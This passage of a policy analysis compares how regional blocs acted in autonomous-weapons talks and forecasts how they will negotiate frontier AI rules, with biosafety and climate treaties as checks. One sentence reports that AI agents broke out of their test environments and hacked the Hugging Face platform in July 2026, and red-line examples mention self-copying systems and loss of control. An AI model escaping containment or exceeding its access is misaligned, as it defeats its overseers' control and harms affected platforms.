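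At a preparatory meeting in May, the Group of 77 had come closer to asking for binding rules, arguing that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks". The AI Act also refers to systemic risks, but the group used the term for different harms. It named discrimination, bias and exclusion, while the EU's code of practice covers weapons, cyber-attacks, manipulation and loss of control. Two blocs can thus call for action on "systemic risks" and want rules for different things, much as the CCW's parties could all accept the word "instrument". The group also objected to measures that restrict flows of technology, which would include American controls on advanced chips, and wanted a "strong and effective voice" for developing countries in setting standards.

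A group's statement can leave out a subject that one of its members raises separately. EJIL: Talk! notes that neither the Group of 77 nor the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, led by China and Zambia, mentioned human rights in its statement. Uruguay, which read the Group of 77's statement, mentioned them in its own. The Freedom Online Coalition, a cross-regional group of 41 countries, made human rights law its central demand, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). EJIL: Talk! concludes that access to technology is the only subject on which the Dialogue could produce commitments.

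Speaking for the Group of Friends, Zambia's ambassador also asked for a common framework for safety cooperation, in which countries would share risk-assessment tools and safety test data. That would suit governments that cannot test frontier models themselves. Alongside this, she warned against unilateral economic measures and defended each state's right to develop AI. Both positions serve China's interests as well as those of poorer members.

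BRICS leaders took a similar line in their statement on AI at the 2025 Rio summit. They stressed fair access, technological autonomy and each country's right to shape its own AI policy, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *BRICS leaders seek governance framework for inclusive access to AI*. Civilian AI was a much easier subject for them than autonomous weapons, because every member wants access and can ask for it without giving anything up.

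The Arab states also coordinated. In June 2026 Saudi Arabia spoke for the League of Arab States about the scientific panel, and the UAE Mission to the UN (2026) aligned itself with both that statement and the Group of 77's. But members have acted separately on rules. Bahrain told the Dialogue that it was leading exploratory work with the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Riyadh, on a study for a global AI treaty. Few other governments raised the idea of a treaty.

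The table compares what the blocs ask for. Where a bloc has no joint statement, the entry reflects its members' speeches.

| Bloc | Access and capacity | Representation | Binding rules | Extreme risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Invests in its own computing; offers to share experience | A role for companies, researchers and campaigners | In force for its own market; requested none worldwide | Covered by its law and code, barely by its Geneva speech |
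| AU and its members | Highest priority: compute, electricity, skills and an African fund | Coordinated African voice in setting norms | Adaptable frameworks or a charter for Africa | Eswatini's remark on control is an exception |
| ASEAN | Support for regulators and local-language AI | Members speak for themselves | Voluntary guides | Mostly through Singapore's research work |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Investment, data and Indigenous languages | Influence on standards | Comparable tests and incident reports; no joint demand for a treaty | No common position |
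| Group of 77 | Highest priority: financing and technology transfer | Strong voice for developing countries, with the UN at the centre | Voluntary approaches not enough; no treaty requested | Not named |
| BRICS | Fair access and technological autonomy | Right of each country to shape AI policy | National laws | Not a main theme |

### The call for red lines and the companies' proposals

In September 2025, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, what people must never do with it, and how to enforce these limits. Examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who announced the call at the UN, later spoke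 for the scientific panel in Geneva.

With less than a month to go, governments have no such agreement and are holding no negotiations that could produce one. Guterres adopted the phrase at the Dialogue, but applied it to human rights and to decisions in courts, hospitals and policing, which he wanted humans to make. None of the 52 governments in the ministers' segment used it. Bahrain's treaty study is the closest any government there came to an answer, although its minister did not present it as one.

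The United States has answered more clearly. In September 2025 a White House official told the Security Council that Washington rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. At the Dialogue, the American representative called voluntary cooperation between government and industry "the only AI security approach agile enough" to meet new challenges. She argued that companies, unlike governments, understand where the technology is heading.

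On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They proposed using perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, as a measure.

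Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit based on it would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward and can add abilities without improving the score much.

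The companies are discussing limits more concretely than any government did in Geneva. No government or bloc seems to have answered either proposal by 5 December, only days after they appeared. Companies would find it hard to go ahead without an answer, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law, and an agreement among American firms would not bind Chinese ones. The Americans' July speech leaves room for a voluntary arrangement of this kind, but the Group of 77's demand for a say in standards conflicts with letting a few companies design the arrangement among themselves.

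## What the weapons talks predict for frontier AI talks

Blocs' behaviour in the weapons talks suggests five forecasts for frontier AI talks. The table pairs each forecast with an observation that would refute it if made by the end of 2028, when the CCW's expert group should finish its work.

| Forecast | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Blocs without frontier developers agree first on access and representation, and later on limits | A bloc with no common position yet, such as CARICOM, adopts one that demands limits and does not ask for access |
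| Blocs that include a developer state, or depend on one, leave the legal form open | The EU, ASEAN or BRICS calls by name for a treaty that limits frontier models |
| Delegations in Geneva or New York speak for a bloc before its headquarters finishes a formal position | The AU adopts a common position that covers frontier risks before the African Group speaks about them at the UN |
| Cross-regional coalitions make the concrete proposals | A standing bloc publishes the first draft treaty or negotiating mandate |
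| A consensus forum produces agreed elements without binding force, and pressure grows for a treaty outside it | A consensus forum that includes China and the United States adopts binding limits, or it stops at non-binding elements and no government starts a process elsewhere |

### What blocs will ask for

A bloc can agree on access quickly because no member loses anything by asking for computing power, money or a seat on a panel. Agreement on limits takes longer because some members hope to build or buy powerful models and others fear them.

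The weapons talks support this forecast only in part. ASEAN's defence ministers agreed on training and technology transfer but avoided the subject of autonomous weapons. Latin American and Caribbean governments, however, called for a treaty in 2023 without asking for anything in return. Few of them wanted autonomous weapons, whereas almost every government wants AI. The forecast therefore depends on how much a bloc's members want the technology.

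The record on frontier AI so far fits the pattern of the weapons talks well. In the consultations for the UN's Global Dialogue, governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings. The South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, argued in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that a handful of large economies cannot decide alone how AI is governed. African participants complained that visa refusals keep their experts out of such meetings and suggested "AI passports", according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*.

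Calls for limits on AI may be catching up with calls for access. At the General Assembly's high-level week in September, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The UN's own summary mentioned control and accountability as well as access. But governments gave these speeches individually, and no bloc without a frontier developer seems to have jointly asked for limits on frontier models.

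The second forecast concerns legal form. A bloc member that develops the technology can veto the word "treaty", and members that depend on an outside developer may avoid the word for fear of losing access or protection. In the weapons talks, the EU promised negotiations on an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and BRICS, which includes Russia, left the subject out. The African Group has no leading developer among its members, but it also left the legal form open in August 2026, probably to get its request past the consensus rule. Open wording can therefore result from a forum's rules as well as from a reluctant member.

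Dependence is more immediate in frontier AI, because a developer can withdraw a model overnight. On 12 June 2026, after an American export-control decision, Anthropic switched off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Aerdts (2026), a Dutch state secretary, confirmed to parliament that European users had lost access because of a domestic American decision in which Europe had no say. Two weeks later, the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI with a non-binding founding declaration. They had probably planned to join before the shutdown, but it did not stop them.

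The EU has signed one treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention, which seems to contradict the forecast. But that convention lets each party choose how to deal with private companies, so governments agreed on the legal form and left open the duties that would have affected developers most. A more accurate forecast is that such blocs will leave open either the legal form or those duties.

### Who will speak, and who will draft

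UN meetings have fixed dates, and diplomats in Geneva or New York can agree on a speech in an afternoon. A formal position has to pass through experts, commissions and ministers. The African Group supported negotiations on autonomous weapons in March 2026, when the AU had been waiting almost two years for its own document. The EU, by contrast, agrees its line in Brussels first, and CARICOM adopted its declaration at home. The forecast that a bloc's UN missions will take a position before its headquarters does applies only where the two work separately, which among these blocs mainly means the AU.

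Even there, the frontier record is mixed. African ministers endorsed a continental AI strategy in 2024, two years before the first Dialogue, so headquarters had a position on development before the talks began. The strategy does not settle what African governments want done about loss of control, and the wider position on AI and security is still unfinished. Visa refusals make the forecast more likely to hold, because resident diplomats have to speak when experts from the capitals cannot travel.

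The next Dialogue takes place in New York in May 2027, which will help test whether the location kept Caribbean governments off the speakers' list in 2026. Article 36's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* points out that many Caribbean and Pacific states lack representation in Geneva or are outside the CCW. If location was the obstacle, CARICOM's diplomats are likely to have a statement ready, perhaps before their heads of government have agreed on anything about frontier AI.

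In the weapons talks, the most detailed draft mandate came from a coalition of seven countries, which had no reluctant members to satisfy. The nearest equivalent for frontier AI is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which leaders and ministers of 21 countries published with the European Commission in September 2026. The signatories included the leaders of Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore.

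*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a call for companies to test models before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks. Governments would share reports of serious incidents and coordinate their standards. UN members would also consider a new international body to set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

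No bloc has published anything as specific. Singapore signed although ASEAN's guides to AI are voluntary. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen signed although the EU had asked for no binding international rules in July. But the call is much vaguer than the seven-country mandate, which set the number of meeting days and a deadline. The leaders named no thresholds and asked UN members only to "consider" a new body. China, France, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States did not sign.

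Coalitions also compete with companies and with pairs of states. OpenAI proposed a way to measure how far models exceed human ability, which no government has done, and China and the United States set up their own channel for AI incidents. The later *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) opens with a more general commitment to AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". The forecast holds for groups of states so far, but the coalitions' proposals are still far from a negotiating text.

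### What a consensus forum will produce

In a consensus forum, any objector can remove words it dislikes, and the words that create duties are usually removed first. States in the weapons talks kept the experts' elements but dropped the word "negotiate".

Some campaigners gave up on the CCW years ago. Human Rights Watch (2022) recommended a treaty process outside it, citing the success of earlier ones. Four years later, no government has started one, and the 50 states in the Irish-led coalition asked for negotiations inside the CCW. Pressure from campaigners is therefore poor evidence that governments will leave a forum. A better sign is a government offering to host a conference elsewhere, as Canada did for mines and Norway did for cluster munitions.

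No forum is negotiating a consensus text on frontier AI, so nobody can test this forecast yet. The four areas of convergence that the Dialogue's co-chairs identified are the closest thing to agreed elements, but no government had to accept them. According to EJIL: Talk!, the speakers said very little about which forum should keep AI from becoming a risk to peace and security. Participants in a Brookings discussion pointed out that the General Assembly has mandated only one more session of the Dialogue. If the Assembly renews the mandate and asks for a text by consensus, the weapons talks suggest that governments will agree on elements but not on anything that would bind them.

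### Biosafety and climate as checks

All five forecasts come from one set of negotiations. Two older cases also involved a few countries that profited from a technology or industry and many more that worried about the consequences.

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety governs international trade in living genetically modified organisms, such as seeds. The main exporters negotiated as the Miami Group: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, Uruguay and the United States. Most other developing countries formed the Like-Minded Group, with the African Group at its centre and the Ethiopian scientist Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher as its best-known negotiator. The Like-Minded Group wanted importing countries to be able to refuse a shipment before it arrived, and someone to be liable for damage.

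Talks collapsed in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, when the Miami Group rejected a text that almost everyone else could accept. Delegates adopted a compromise in Montreal in January 2000. Under it, an exporter must obtain the importing country's consent before the first shipment of a modified seed, and the importer may refuse as a precaution even if the science is uncertain. A lighter procedure applies to crops for food and animal feed, which made up most of the trade. Governments postponed the question of liability and agreed on rules for it only in 2010.

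African governments wanted limits from the beginning, rather than access first, because they expected companies to bring the seeds to them and doubted that their farmers would benefit. The African Group also offered a full draft protocol early in the talks instead of waiting for a cross-regional coalition. But as in the weapons talks, their diplomats moved ahead of headquarters. The Organisation of African Unity finished its model law on biotechnology safety only in 2001.

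The result contradicts the last forecast too, because a forum that worked by consensus adopted a binding protocol. Exporters had reason to accept it because importing countries could restrict imports anyway and European consumers were already rejecting modified food, so common rules were better than dozens of different bans. The United States was not a party to the parent convention and had no formal power to block the text. It never joined the protocol, and neither did Argentina, Australia or Canada.

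In the climate talks, small island states formed an alliance in 1990 that now has 39 members. They emit very little, and rising seas threaten to submerge some of them. In 1994 they submitted a draft protocol that would have required industrialised countries to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2005. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding cuts, but they averaged only about 5% and were due later. The islands also asked in 1991 for a global fund for climate damage, which governments agreed to set up in 2022.

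The Paris Agreement of 2015 is a useful comparison because the climate talks also work by consensus. Every country accepted a binding duty to submit a national target and report on it, but not to meet it. On the last day, the American delegation had one "shall" changed to "should" in a sentence about developed countries' emission cuts. A cross-regional coalition convened by the Marshall Islands helped get the small island states' goal of 1.5°C into the text, as something to pursue. In 2023 the island states and their allies also took the subject outside the talks by getting the General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion on states' climate obligations, which the court gave in 2025.

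Both cases suggest changes to the forecasts. A bloc is likely to demand limits first and write its own draft if its members expect a technology to bring them harm and little benefit. Most developing countries do not see frontier AI this way now, but those that suffer a serious AI-enabled attack could come to. The consensus forecast also needs narrowing, because governments may accept binding duties to report and publish while refusing binding limits. For frontier AI, this would mean a treaty that requires incident reports and test results but does not limit what anyone may build.

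### Where the comparison with weapons fails

Autonomous weapons are within reach of many armies, but frontier models are not. The United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to the UN scientific panel's report as summarised by Brookings. A frontier AI treaty would therefore need agreement from fewer governments than the CCW does, but each would matter more. The mine ban treaty removed mines from most of the world's armies even without the major powers. A frontier AI treaty without China and the United States would cover perhaps a tenth of that computing power.

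Private companies also have a much larger role. Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect* that a few firms decide what to build, how fast, with which safeguards and when to release it. Leaders at the G7 summit in June 2026 discussed regulation over lunch with the heads of AI companies. No arms manufacturer has had such a role in the CCW. But Chesterman adds that states still have great power over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves. The American export-control decision of June 2026 is an example. A common position that only governments have accepted may be enough if they include the governments that host the developers.

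Governments might also be less reluctant to limit frontier AI than to limit weapons. A drone that picks its own targets mostly endangers the other side, so an army can gain by refusing limits, but an AI system that escapes human control would also harm the country that built it. In the five-member model, a developer state's preference on loss of control would be well above 0, and a text could be fairly strict. The US–China agreement on AI incidents is consistent with this.

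This argument works only if governments believe the danger is real. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, called existential risk an "ideological fixation" in 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. The danger became harder to dismiss in July 2026, when AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked the platform Hugging Face. But even a government that takes the risk seriously may be more worried about a rival getting ahead.

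Verification may also be easier than for autonomous drones. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity, and inspectors could count the chips and measure the power. About 90% of the capacity is in two countries, so a few agreements could cover most of it. These inspections could miss dangerous abilities that developers add after training, which takes much less computing power, and stolen models, which need no training.

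Easier verification would remove an excuse for refusing limits but would not make governments want them. Nearly 40% of all arms control agreements have no oversight, according to Uppsala University (2026), whose researchers call this a political choice. They found that countries built most of the independent inspection systems between the 1970s and the 1990s and have been losing them for thirty years.

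Finally, many governments want frontier AI, which makes them wary of limits that could exclude them. But their interest also gives developer states something to offer, which they lacked in the CCW talks. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them but kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology. A frontier AI agreement could likewise combine limits with access, in which case the first forecast would be wrong about the order.

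### Where it holds

The weapons talks closely resemble the frontier AI talks in some ways. The same foreign ministries instruct the delegations to both, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres raised frontier AI and "killer robots" in one speech at the Dialogue, according to allAfrica's *From Ai to 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The people overlap less, because digital ministers gave most of the speeches at the Dialogue, while disarmament ambassadors negotiate in the CCW. Blocs will therefore bring their habits and procedures to frontier AI, but may not send anyone who remembers September's late deletions.

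The United States, which warned of centralised control over military AI in 2025, objects to global rules on frontier AI in similar terms. In September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, and Kratsios told the council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia, the other main objector in the CCW, matters less in frontier AI talks because it has little of the technology. China prefers to keep talks on both military and frontier AI in the UN, though it has so far made few commitments about its own models.

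Definitions are also causing the same kind of trouble. The CCW needed years to describe an autonomous weapon and still left room for dispute. In frontier AI, the EU decides which models fall under its strictest rules mainly by the amount of computing used to train them. An American executive order of June 2026 sets up a classified process for deciding which models are "covered frontier models", so other governments may not know which ones are. After the leaders' summit in September, the White House said that China and the United States had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). It is unclear how either term would help decide which models a rule covers.

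The forecasts about who speaks and who drafts should transfer best, because they come from how blocs work. The forecasts about what developers will accept depend on interests, which is where military and frontier AI differ most. All five forecasts assume that no major crisis occurs. Chesterman argues that major changes in global institutions have needed a crisis, such as the world wars that came before the League of Nations and the UN. A catastrophe involving AI could lead governments to accept within weeks terms they had refused for years.

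### What others have concluded from earlier treaties

Few authors have used the autonomous weapons talks to predict what will happen to frontier AI. The most direct attempt is in a company newsletter, Electe's *The Treaty That Explains Everything* (2026). About seven months before the November conference, it predicted that the weapons treaty would fail and called the reason the best predictor of global AI rules over the next decade. It was right about the conference. But one failure under a consensus rule is weak evidence about a forum that votes or a deal between two governments, and the biosafety and climate cases ended differently.

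Researchers have more often used nuclear, chemical and other security agreements as precedents for AI. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws lessons from several of them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews how scholars use nuclear precedents, including the objection that governments do not agree about the risks of AI as they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. Several overlapping institutions may be more likely to govern AI than a single agency.

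The legal scholar Matthijs Maas compares civilian, military and advanced AI in a book that Chesterman reviews. Maas doubts that governments can usefully ban AI techniques, because most also have harmless uses, and he would focus on what systems can do. He also sees small, like-minded groups as a way to settle norms that others later adopt, which fits the forecast about coalitions. Chesterman objects that this takes time and that the world may not have enough of it.

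### Who has to negotiate

People who agree that frontier AI needs international rules disagree about who should write them. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in Foreign Affairs in 2023 that China and the United States had to start, as Washington and Moscow had done with nuclear weapons. The distribution of computing power supports their argument, and so does the September summit. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the two governments agreed there to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November.

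However, the agreement covers only communication after something goes wrong. It does not limit what either country builds, and the one-page Chinese statement had few details. The two governments were also still negotiating over tariffs and rare earths, so a trade dispute could interrupt the talks. Other countries would have no say in the rules, though an accident could harm them too.

The 21 governments behind the September call hold a second view, that middle powers can lead. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, did not sign the call but said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during the United Kingdom's coming G20 presidency. Middle powers have some leverage because the EU can set conditions for selling AI in its market, and a Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. The Cartagena Protocol is a good precedent because importers obtained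 binding rules from exporters that needed their markets.

But the importers in 2000 could buy their grain elsewhere, while governments that want the best AI models have few suppliers. After losing access in June, the Dutch and German governments asked for controls and also sought closer cooperation with Washington. A middle-power coalition could more easily agree on testing standards and incident reports for models sold in its members' markets than on limits for models in California or Hangzhou.

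The third view is that only the UN can make legitimate rules. Its supporters include Guterres, the South Centre, and Camelli and de Mooij (2026) in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They can point to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*, which reports that 118 countries belonged to none of the major AI initiatives in 2024 and only seven belonged to all of them. Rules made without those 118 countries may not cover the places where people misuse the models, and the excluded governments may see little reason to help enforce the rules.

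The weapons talks are the strongest evidence against relying on talks among all states to limit frontier AI, since the votes of 163 states in New York did not change Russia's position in Geneva. The UN's new AI bodies look mostly powerless but could still set the agenda, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025). In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish China's alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

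The three views conflict less if governments use each route for different subjects. Only China and the United States could limit most frontier development, and the UN is where poorer countries can press for access. Coalitions can work on tests and incident reports without waiting for the two powers or the UN. The 21 leaders asked UN members for a new international body, so they did not treat these routes as alternatives.
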